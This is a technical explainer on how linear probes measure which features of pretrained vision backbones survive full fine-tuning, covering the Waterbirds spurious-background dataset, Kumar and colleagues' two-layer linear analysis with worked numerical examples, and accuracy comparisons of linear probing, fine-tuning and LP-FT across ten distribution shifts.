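# Linear probes as a test of which features survive full fine-tuning in pretrained vision models

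## What a linear probe measures and what fine-tuning changes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal features while keeping the network's own weights fixed. If the probe can distinguish photographs of gulls from photographs of woodpeckers, the features encode that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In fine-tuning, engineers take a network trained on a large, general collection of images and train it further on a narrower task. This usually raises accuracy on the new task, but the resulting network may base its answers on the wrong part of the picture, such as the scenery behind an animal. The network may have lost the information about the animal, or it may still encode that information but give it little weight. Its predictions alone can't distinguish these cases, but probes fitted before and after fine-tuning can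 help.

### Backbone and head

The image classifiers in these experiments have two parts. The *backbone* is every layer below the final linear layer, and it turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $g(x)$, a list of $k$ numbers. The *head* is the final linear layer, which turns the feature vector into class scores. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole model as

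$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $B$ stands for the weights of the backbone and $v$ for those of the head. With two classes a single vector $v$ is enough, since a positive score can mean one class and a negative score the other. With more classes the head has one weight vector for each. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that appears in many of these experiments, $k$ is 2,048.

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean one of the numbers in the feature vector that the backbone computes, or a property of the picture, such as the shape of a bird or the presence of water. A property may not correspond to any single number in the vector, so a probe combines all the numbers.

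The starting weights $B_0$ come from pretraining, often on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For a new task, *full fine-tuning* uses gradient descent to change both $B$ and $v$, starting from $B_0$ and, usually, a random head. *Linear probing* keeps the backbone at $B_0$ and trains only a new head. Kumar and colleagues also study a combination, *LP-FT*, which does linear probing first, then full fine-tuning starting from the resulting head.

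Kumar and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss over the same weights, and differ only in where they start. The loss does not reward the network for keeping what it learned in pretraining, so what survives depends on the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes from them.

### A waterbird on land

Suppose the new task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the image is a mallard in front of a bamboo forest. Such images come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study misleading backgrounds. They pasted birds cut out of one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

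The shape of the bird is the *core feature*, the property that defines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*: it goes along with the label in the training data but is no part of what the label means. Label and background together make four groups, and their sizes are very unequal. Sagawa and colleagues give 4,795 training images in all, of which only 56 are waterbirds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list all four sizes, though they attach them to the groups in an order that clashes with that figure of 56. Going by the dataset's makers, the counts are these:

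| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of these images, or 95%, but wrong about every mallard in a forest. Such a rule is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on *in-distribution* test images, which come from the same source as the training data, and fails on *out-of-distribution* images, which come from a different source. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. The paper also describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network learned to classify them by position. Rules based on position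 and shape score the same on in-distribution images, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network follows.

For this reason researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

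### How to fit a probe

The linear probe in its present form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio wanted to follow what happens to an image as it passes through a network, and they compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

1. Freeze the backbone. No gradient from the probe may reach it, so that taking the measurement leaves the network as it was.
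2. Run every image through the backbone once and store the feature vectors. Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 stored vectors a second from disk, which matters because fitting takes many passes over the data.
3. Fit a logistic regression from the stored vectors to the labels $y_i$, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\big[\operatorname{softmax}(W g(x_i) + b)\big]_{y_i} + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

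4. Choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ on validation images. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) describes a typical search: set aside a random 20% of the training images, try 96 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$, then refit on the whole training set with the best one.
5. Measure accuracy on test images that played no part in the fitting.

The last step is essential because, with thousands of numbers per image and few images, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Its accuracy on the training images would then be worthless as a measurement. The optimisation problem in step 3 is convex, unlike that of a deeper classifier, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A difference between two probe scores therefore comes from the features or the data, and hardly ever from an unlucky run.

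The probe is restricted to a linear classifier because it tests whether such a classifier can use the information in the features, rather than whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio note that no layer can add information about the image, so the raw pixels always contain at least as much as the feature vector. But in their test of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, linear probes for the 1,000 classes had an error of 99% at the input and 31% after the last block of layers. The network's layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. Since the model's own head is also linear, the probe covers the same kind of rule that a different head could have applied to the same features.

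A feature is *readable* if a linear probe recovers it from the backbone's output on held-out images. An unreadable feature may still be present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in language models where a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear probes did. The choice of layer also matters, especially when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports such a comparison for a vision model, with probes at successive layers. Before fine-tuning, when the new images differed a lot from the pretraining images, accuracy peaked at the intermediate layers and fell towards the end. After fine-tuning, it rose all the way to the final layers. A researcher who probed only the final output would see a gain, but part of that gain could be information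 that was already available at the intermediate layers before fine-tuning.

### A classifier and a measuring instrument

Linear probing and fitting a linear probe are the same computation, and the shared name causes some confusion. Kumar and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote. They use linear probing to adapt a model, and they compare the resulting classifier with a fully fine-tuned one. Alain and Bengio fit the classifier only to get its score, and can discard the weights afterward.

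A linear probe's limited flexibility makes its score a sensible measure of a backbone. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, reports that fine-tuning beats a linear classifier on most datasets. It argues, however, that fine-tuning can hide the failures of pretraining because it adapts the features to each dataset. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) notes that researchers often prefer the linear classifier, despite its lower accuracy, because it needs far less compute.

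The two purposes also call for different training images. Someone adapting a model fits the head on whatever data the task provides. On Waterbirds that data is skewed, and a head fitted to it can rely on the background, just as a whole network can. A low worst-group score would then reflect the skewed data more than the quality of the backbone's features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fit their logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. They keep all the images of the smallest group, draw the same number from each of the others, repeat this ten times with different draws and average the weights. The resulting head serves both purposes, because its score measures how well the backbone represents the bird and its weights can replace the original head.

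### Before, after, and the difference

Around fine-tuning there are three places to put a probe.

| Placement | Question | For the mallard in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained backbone | What could a head read before the new task began? | Did pretraining already separate waterbirds from landbirds? |
| Fine-tuned backbone | What can a new head read now, whatever the model's own head does? | Can a new head recognise the mallard even if the fine-tuned model calls it a landbird? |
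| Both, with one fixed target; subtract the scores | Did fine-tuning make this feature easier or harder to read? | Is the shape of the bird more or less readable than it was? |

The third row requires a separate probe for each backbone, because fine-tuning may move the same information to a different direction in the feature vector, where the old probe would miss it. The target, the images, the balance of groups and the method of choosing $\lambda$ must all stay the same. Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. On 56 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues could avoid small test groups because they made the images themselves, and in their test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

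Researchers can choose what the probe predicts, and the same pair of backbones can give different answers for different targets. The obvious target is the task label, waterbird or landbird, on images with the same skew as the training data. To measure the core feature on Waterbirds, a researcher uses that same label but balances the groups so that the background no longer helps. To measure the spurious feature, the researcher uses the background as the label instead. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fit one classifier to predict the bird and another to predict the background from the same features, and report worst-group accuracy for both. The target may also be unrelated to the new task, as Alain and Bengio noted. For example, one could probe a model fine-tuned on Waterbirds for types of building in satellite images,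 to find out whether learning about birds weakened its other features.

### Readable, moved, learned, used

A probe directly measures only whether a feature is readable. Researchers also use probe scores to conclude that fine-tuning moved the feature, that the network learned it in training, or that the model uses it.

Kumar and colleagues measure how far fine-tuning moves an image's features by the Euclidean distance $\lVert g_B(x) - g_{B_0}(x)\rVert$ between its feature vectors before and after. This distance doesn't show whether a linear probe can still read a feature. If fine-tuning only rotated every feature vector by the same rotation $R$, the distances could be large, yet a new probe with weights $WR^\top$ would give exactly the same scores at the same penalty. If a feature shows up only as small differences along one direction, flattening that direction would destroy the feature while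 hardly moving any vector. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026), astronomers searching Euclid space telescope images for gravitational lenses probed each block of a vision transformer for lenses and separately computed a similarity score between the blocks of the original and fine-tuned models. The early blocks had barely changed and the last ones had changed a great deal. The team used the probe results and similarity scores together to decide which blocks to freeze.

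Fine-tuning can distort features or lose them. In *feature distortion*, the features of inputs like the training data change more than those of other inputs. In *feature loss*, even a newly fitted head, given suitable data, can no longer recover the feature. A distorted feature may still be readable with a new head, in which case the damage can be repaired without changing the backbone.

It is harder to tell whether the network *learned* a feature, because probes can read some features from networks that learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a sufficiently rich set of random features also permits an accurate linear readout. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that a high score may come from the probe's capacity, the network's architecture or information plainly available in the input. If a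 probe can read bird shape from a model fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the model may have learned it during fine-tuning or during ImageNet pretraining, and we can't tell which without also probing the pretrained backbone.

A feature is *used* if changing it alters the model's own predictions, so a test for use has to change something. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three stages. The first is a probe that works on ordinary held-out data. The second is the same probe, without refitting, on inputs altered so that the true answer changes. Only in the third do the researchers shift the network's internal activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model relies on that signal. The gap between reading and using is easy to see in the simplest case. Let $w$ be the direction along which a probe reads the shape of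 the bird, and push a feature vector a distance $\alpha$ along it. The model's score becomes

$$v^\top\big(g(x) + \alpha w\big) = v^\top g(x) + \alpha\, v^\top w .$$

If the head's weights $v$ are perpendicular to $w$, the last term is zero. The push can then change the probe's reading of the mallard by any amount without changing the model's answer.

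## A two-layer linear model: why fine-tuning moves some features and leaves others

Nobody can write down the path that gradient descent takes through a ResNet-50. To find out what fine-tuning does to features, Kumar and colleagues replace the backbone with a single matrix $B$, so that the whole model is

$$f(x) = v^\top B x .$$

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, which $B$ turns into $k$ features. The task is regression, so each label is a number and the loss is the squared difference between score and label. The model is linear in $x$ but not in its weights, because $v$ and $B$ multiply each other. As a result, there is no known formula for the path the weights take during fine-tuning, except in very special cases.

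The labels follow the noiseless rule $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, where $v_\star$ is a perfect head and $B_\star$ a perfect backbone. The same rule holds in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The head and backbone combine into the vector $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. The pretrained backbone $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$, and both have orthonormal rows (each of length 1, all perpendicular). The training inputs span a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$, with $m < d - k$, so many directions appear in no training input. Kumar and colleagues suggest sizes of about $d = 10{,}000$, $m = 5{,}000$ and $k = 100$. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

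### Directions missing from the training data

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the training inputs and let $Y$ hold their labels. The training loss is $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the backbone is

$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

(The main text of the paper prints this as $2v(Y - XBv)^\top X$, with the sign reversed and a transpose missing. The appendix has the form above, and the argument works with either.)

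If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient $\nabla_B$ ends in the factor $X$, so $\nabla_B u = 0$ too. No update changes $Bu$, and the features of $u$ stay as pretraining left them. For directions inside $S$, the gradient is generally nonzero, so the features change.

This is feature distortion in its simplest form. The model's score for $u$, $v^\top B u$, can still change because the head $v$ is changing. The head adapts to features that fine-tuning has moved, and the model then applies it to the unchanged features of $u$.

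### Why a poor head makes the features move

None of this would matter if the head could do all the fitting while $B$ stayed still. To see why it can't, let $r = XB^\top v - Y$ be the vector of training errors. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2BX^\top r, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -2v\,r^\top X .$$

By the product rule, $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ both change at the rate $-2(BX^\top r v^\top + v r^\top X B^\top)$. Their difference therefore never changes:

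$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top .$$

In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this conservation law for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them. They wanted to explain why the layers of a network trained from small random weights end up with similar magnitudes. When the weights start small, the conserved difference starts near zero, and gradient flow keeps it there.

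With a pretrained backbone and a new head, the difference starts at a different value. If the head is zero and $B_0$ has orthonormal rows, the difference is $-I$, because only the backbone has nonzero weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls a network "$\lambda$-balanced" if its difference is $\lambda$ times the identity, and shows that $\lambda$ stays the same throughout training, so here it stays at $-1$.

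With a single feature, the law reduces to $v^2 - \lVert B\rVert^2 = \text{constant}$, so $v^2$ and $\lVert B\rVert^2$ must change by the same amount. $B$ can change only along the training directions, so if the head starts far from the right value and has to change a lot, the features of the training inputs have to change with it.

### An example with three inputs

In this example, $d = 3$, $k = 1$ and the pretrained features are perfect, so $B_0 = B_\star = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The true head is 1, so $w_\star = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The only training input is $(1, 0, 0)$, with label 0.8.

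Linear probing keeps $B_0$ and solves $0.8v = 0.8$. It finds $v = 1$, which is right for every possible input.

Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes both parts. Only the first entry of $B$ can move; call it $b$. The conservation law gives $v^2 - (b^2 + 0.36) = -1$, and fitting the training input requires $vb = 0.8$. Substituting one into the other yields $b^4 - 0.64b^2 - 0.64 = 0$, so $b \approx 1.087$ and $v \approx 0.736$. Since the law holds throughout, it also gives the points on the way there:

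| Head $v$ | First entry of $B$ | Score for $(1,0,0)$, truth 0.8 | Score for $(0,1,0)$, truth 0.6 | Distance from $w_\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.838 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.742 |
| 0.50 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.300 | 0.445 |
| 0.736 | 1.087 | 0.800 | 0.442 | 0.158 |

The fine-tuned model gets the training input exactly right but outputs 0.442 instead of 0.6 for $(0,1,0)$. Its feature for the training input grew by about a third, so a head of 0.736 was enough to reach the label. The feature for $(0,1,0)$ did not grow, so the same head is too small for that input. Stopping early wouldn't help here, because the distance from the true rule falls throughout training and ends at 0.158.

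LP-FT starts fine-tuning from the probed head, $v = 1$. The training error is already zero, so both gradients are zero and nothing moves.

### Theorem 3.3: a lower bound on the error

The main theorem turns this into a general bound. Let $L_{\text{ood}}$ be the average squared error on out-of-distribution inputs. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right).$$

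- $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the out-of-distribution inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their mean square in the direction where they vary least. It has to be positive for the bound to have any force: an error in a direction that no test input contains costs nothing.
- $\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ is the largest principal angle between $R_0$, the space spanned by the rows of $B_0$, and $S^\perp$, the directions perpendicular to all training inputs. To find its cosine, project every unit vector of $R_0$ onto $S^\perp$ and take the shortest length that remains. The theorem requires this to be above zero, which means that inputs the training data never touched can produce every possible feature vector.
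- $\varphi$ is the alignment error of the initial head, with $\varphi^2 = \lvert (v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\rvert$. For a zero head it equals $\lVert v_\star\rVert^2$. A random Gaussian head does little better, whatever its variance, since it would have to land close to one particular value by luck.
- $\varepsilon$ is the pretraining error. It is at least the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$, after rotating one to match the other as well as possible.

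The bound subtracts the pretraining error, so worse pretraining lowers it. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred to add this error, but they could not rule out that the errors of pretraining and fine-tuning cancel, although they think this very unlikely.

The proof assumes that a fine-tuned model is accurate everywhere and derives a contradiction. On $S^\perp$ the features are still the pretrained ones, and they cover every possible feature vector, so the head must be close to $v_\star$ for the model to be accurate there. Multiplying the conservation law by $v_\star$ on both sides shows that moving the head this far also changes $\lVert B^\top v_\star\rVert$. But a model with head $v_\star$ is accurate on the training directions only if $B^\top v_\star$ is still close to its initial value. The example shows the same conflict. A correct score for $(0,1,0)$ requires $v = 1$. The conservation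 law then gives $b = \sqrt{1.64} \approx 1.28$, so the training input would score 1.28 instead of 0.8.

We can check the bound on the example by setting $\Sigma$ to the identity. The projection of $B_0$ onto $S^\perp$ has length 0.6, $\varphi$ and $\lVert w_\star\rVert$ are both 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0. The bound is $0.6 \times \tfrac14 = 0.15$, and the actual error is 0.158.

Such a close match is partly luck, and the printed inequality isn't quite right, because the proof drops constant factors near the end. The bound therefore holds only up to a constant. With $B_0 = (0.9, 0.436, 0)$ and a training label of 0.9, the same calculation ends at an error of 0.103, slightly below the printed bound of 0.109. The qualitative result, that the error stays above zero, still holds.

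The bound can also be far too low. If the head in the example starts at $-1$, $\varphi$ is zero because it compares squares, and so the bound is zero too. But fine-tuning then ends at $v = -1$ and $B = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which gives $(0,1,0)$ a score of $-0.6$, an error of 1.2. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ weakens the bound further in high dimensions. At the sizes quoted above, a random training subspace gives a cosine of about 0.6, and the bound for a target of length 1 and a zero head is about 0.015. The bound shows that fine-tuning must produce errors somewhere outside the training data, but it is little use for predicting their size.

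The theorem applies whenever test inputs contain directions outside the training span, as Kumar and colleagues point out in their slides on the paper. It therefore doesn't strictly need a shift between training and test images. With very few training examples, even test inputs from the same source contain such directions.

### Three comparisons with linear probing

The lower bound applies only to fine-tuning, so comparing fine-tuning with linear probing requires more assumptions. In-distribution inputs must span a subspace of dimension $m$ with $k < m < d - k$, and there must be at least $m$ training examples. The feature directions must also not be exactly orthogonal to the training subspace or its complement, a condition that a randomly chosen subspace violates with probability zero.

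Under these conditions, *Theorem 3.5* shows that as the pretrained backbone approaches the perfect one, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to fine-tuning's goes to zero in probability, however long fine-tuning has run. Linear probing's error shrinks with the pretraining error, while fine-tuning's error stays bounded away from zero by Theorem 3.3. For Gaussian inputs, the appendix gives a threshold on the pretraining error below which linear probing has lower out-of-distribution error than fine-tuning. The threshold gets stricter as $k$ grows and as the feature directions come closer to a right angle with either subspace.

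By contrast, *Proposition 3.6* shows that fine-tuning has the lower in-distribution error with probability 1 if the true rule is not an exact combination of the pretrained features and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. In a two-layer linear network, every local minimum of this loss is global, so fine-tuning perfectly fits the training data, which span everything in-distribution. Linear probing has only $k$ weights for $m > k$ directions and can't fit them all. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) similarly warns that freezing the first layer of a deep linear network after pretraining can harm the result.

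*Proposition 3.7* compares LP-FT with fine-tuning from a random head, assuming perfect features. Fine-tuning from a random head then has a positive out-of-distribution error at all times. LP-FT has none because, as in the example, the probed head is already exact, so there is no gradient. The proof also requires the training inputs to determine the head completely, which takes at least $k$ independent directions.

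With $k = m = 1$, the example satisfies the conditions of Theorem 3.3 and Proposition 3.7. It doesn't satisfy the conditions of the other two results because they require more training directions than features.

### Distortion and loss

The fine-tuned model in the example gives the wrong output for $(0,1,0)$. Fitting a new head on data that cover both directions tests whether the model's backbone has lost anything.

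The fine-tuned feature is $(1.087, 0.6, 0)$. The best single weight for reproducing both 0.8 and 0.6 is $v \approx 0.798$, which gives 0.867 and 0.479 and only reduces the total error from 0.158 to 0.139. A head with one weight cannot recover both values exactly, because it can rescale the feature but not change its direction. By the strict standard of exact recovery, this model therefore shows feature loss.

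Now the model has a second feature. The rows of $B_0$ are $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the target, training input and zero head are the same as before. Fine-tuning ends with the rows $(0.961, 0.6, 0)$ and $(-0.721, 0.8, 0)$ and a head of about $(0.533, -0.400)$. The fine-tuned model's score for $(0,1,0)$ is exactly 0, which is worse than with one feature. Linear probing on the single training input also gives 0, since one label can't determine two weights. But the two changed features are still independent and have lost no information, so a new head of about $(0.893, 0.080)$ scores both inputs correctly.

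Two features are enough here because only two input directions matter. Exact recovery is much harder in the high-dimensional setting of Theorem 3.3. Even with perfect pretraining, $v_\star$ is the only head that fits the untouched directions, and it fits the training directions only if fine-tuning left $B^\top v_\star$ unchanged. By the conservation law, that would require $(v^\top v_\star)^2$ to be the same before and after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning will usually cause some loss in that setting, if loss means that no head reproduces the true rule exactly.

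A classifier needs much less than that. Suppose the labels in the one-feature example were only "positive" and "negative". The fine-tuned feature points about 8 degrees away from the true direction, so if inputs were spread evenly over all directions, the two rules would disagree on about 4% of them. Most experiments would count the rule as readable at 96% accuracy, even though the backbone has strictly "lost" it. The size of the loss therefore matters more than whether there is any, and the theorems do not give that size for a newly fitted head.

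### When the pretrained features are imperfect

Kumar and colleagues have no theorem on LP-FT for imperfect pretrained features, and real features are never perfect. Their method gives lower bounds on the error, but showing that LP-FT does well would require an upper bound. In the slides, they call their analysis of LP-FT "very toy".

A case with one feature can still be solved by hand, and it shows why a general result is hard to get. Take four input dimensions, a slightly wrong pretrained feature $B_0 = (\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23, 0)$, and training inputs along the first two axes with labels $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. No training input contains the third axis. Linear probing settles on $v = 0.8$ and gets both training labels wrong. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both fit them exactly, but end with different heads, about 0.719 and 0.888. Their scores on the third axis differ accordingly:

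| Method | Score on the unseen axis | Error if the truth is 0.667 | Error if the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ | 0.480 | 0.187 | 0.020 |
| LP-FT | 0.592 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

LP-FT is best on the unseen axis and full fine-tuning worst if the true value is 0.667, but the order reverses if it is 0.5. The training data are identical in both columns, so they cannot be used to tell which case holds. When pretraining has its own errors, the outcome depends on how they happen to combine with the errors of fine-tuning.

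### From a matrix to a network

The argument is weaker for a real backbone. The full conservation law holds only when there is no nonlinearity between neighbouring layers. For ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, Du and colleagues prove only that the difference between the squared lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors stays constant. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so the conserved quantities can drift even in the linear case.

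The claim that features outside the training span stay fixed also becomes softer. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, study nonlinear networks through the neural tangent kernel, a first-order approximation to training. In it, the features $\phi(x)$ of an input change by

$$\eta \sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i ,$$

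where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the initial head and $\delta_i$ is the model's initial error on training example $i$. The kernel $\Theta^\phi(x, x_i)$ measures how far an update made for $x_i$ also changes the features of $x$. In the linear model it is just the inner product of $x$ and $x_i$, which is zero for perpendicular inputs, and the earlier result comes back. In a deep network it will rarely be exactly zero. One should then expect the features of unfamiliar images to move less than those of the training images, but not to stay put.

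The formula suggests a second reason why LP-FT protects features. Linear probing makes the errors $\delta_i$ smaller, as Kumar and colleagues argued, but with the usual classification loss it also makes the head's weights much larger. With a larger head, a small movement of the features changes the scores a lot, so the features need to move less to fit the labels. Tomihari and Sato find support for this in experiments on language models. However, the approximation predicts no change in the features when the head starts at zero, whereas in the three-input example the feature grew by a third. It grew because $v$ and $B$ increased together, an effect that a first-order approximation around the starting point leaves out.

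Pretraining may also affect which features survive in ways that $\varepsilon$ does not capture. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, note that earlier theories mostly cover linear networks of this kind or the kernel approximation. They analyse a different simple network, in which each input has its own pair of weights, so training can make the network use only a few inputs. Whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features or learns new ones depends on how large the weights were before pretraining and how that size was divided between the layers. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network do both, which helps when the new task needs only some of the old features. In their experiments with ResNets on small images, initial scale also affected accuracy. They measure error on the new task but do not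 test whether features the task does not use remain readable.

The linear model does not include shortcuts. One true rule holds for every input, and the model's errors come from directions absent from the training data. In Waterbirds, the training images contain birds and backgrounds in every combination. A model that relies on the background does so even though both features appeared thousands of times in training, and none of these theorems predicts which feature a model will rely on or what happens to the other.

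## Ten distribution shifts: linear probing against full fine-tuning

According to the linear theory, linear probing should beat full fine-tuning out-of-distribution if the pretrained features are good enough, but the theorems give no useful estimate of the margin. Kumar and colleagues measured it on real images, using ten pairs of training and test sources. These were the average accuracies:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
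|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning is about 2 points more accurate than linear probing in-distribution and about 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution. These gaps vary widely between datasets. Because the models' heads were trained only on in-distribution labels, we can't tell from these results whether the fine-tuned backbones lost any information.

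### Datasets, backbones and tuning

The ten shifts come from only six training sets, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each serve for more than one test.

| Training images | Out-of-distribution test images | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small pictures in 10 categories | STL; CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
| Entity-30: ImageNet photographs in 30 broad categories | Other subcategories of the same 30 | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
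| Living-17: ImageNet photographs of 17 kinds of animal | Other subcategories of the same 17 | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
| DomainNet: sketches in 40 categories | Photographs, paintings and clip art | ResNet-50, CLIP |
| FMoW: satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | ResNet-50, MoCo-TP |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2; ImageNet-R; ImageNet-Sketch; ImageNet-A | ViT-B/16, CLIP |

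The shifts vary a lot in size. CIFAR-10.1 was collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, and its creators called the difference "a minute distributional shift". ImageNetV2 is a similar replica of ImageNet. In Living-17, by contrast, the bears in the training images are black bears and sloth bears, while those in the test images are brown bears and polar bears.

MoCo pretrains a network without labels by teaching it to match different views of the same picture. The MoCo-v2 backbone learned from ImageNet photographs, and MoCo-TP from satellite images. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time. The test data are "out-of-distribution" only relative to the fine-tuning data. Living-17 and Entity-30 consist of ImageNet photographs, so the MoCo-v2 backbone had already trained on pictures of animals like the ones in the test set, though without their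 labels.

Kumar and colleagues chose each backbone to suit its task. They used a satellite model for satellite images and CLIP for DomainNet, because pretraining on ImageNet alone doesn't give high accuracy there. They expected that full fine-tuning might outperform linear probing with less suitable backbones. The averages therefore apply when a well-matched pretrained model is available.

For full fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates and used in-distribution validation images to choose the rate and the stopping point. For linear probing, they chose the penalty strength on the same images. They repeated every setting three times, except on ImageNet, where they tried only three learning rates and ran each setting once to save compute. On ImageNet they also trained the fine-tuned model on randomly cropped and flipped images, and the other two methods on plain ones. That difference doesn't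 explain the gap, since fine-tuning without the crops and flips did worse on both kinds of test.

### Accuracy on each shift

| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Lead of linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
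| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Linear probing outperforms full fine-tuning on eight of the ten distribution shifts. It does worse on the two replica datasets, as the theory predicts when test images closely resemble the training data.

The evidence that linear probing does better is stronger than the evidence for its average lead of 7 points. Most of that average comes from the top three rows. Without them, the average lead is 1.2 points, and the median lead over all ten is 4.5. Two of the top three rows, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, also come from the same fine-tuned model, which Kumar and colleagues trained only once per setting.

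DomainNet was the only one of the six training sets where linear probing beat fine-tuning even in-distribution, by 89.4% to 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at about 20,000 images, may be too small for fine-tuning. Part of the 24-point out-of-distribution gap may therefore reflect generally poor fine-tuning, rather than a trade of out-of-distribution accuracy for in-distribution accuracy. The gap is widest on ordinary photographs, where linear probing reached 87.2% and fine-tuning 55.3%. A head fitted only to sketches could evidently use the pretrained CLIP features to tell apart objects in photographs, but the model did this much less well after fine-tuning on sketches.

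LP-FT had the highest in-distribution accuracy on every training set except FMoW, where it reached 51.8% and full fine-tuning reached 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues count LP-FT as best on all ten out-of-distribution tests, although linear probing scored slightly higher on Entity-30 (63.2% against 62.3%), a difference within the margin of error. On STL, LP-FT scored 90.7%, well above linear probing and full fine-tuning. So changing the backbone can improve accuracy on unfamiliar images if training starts from a suitable head.

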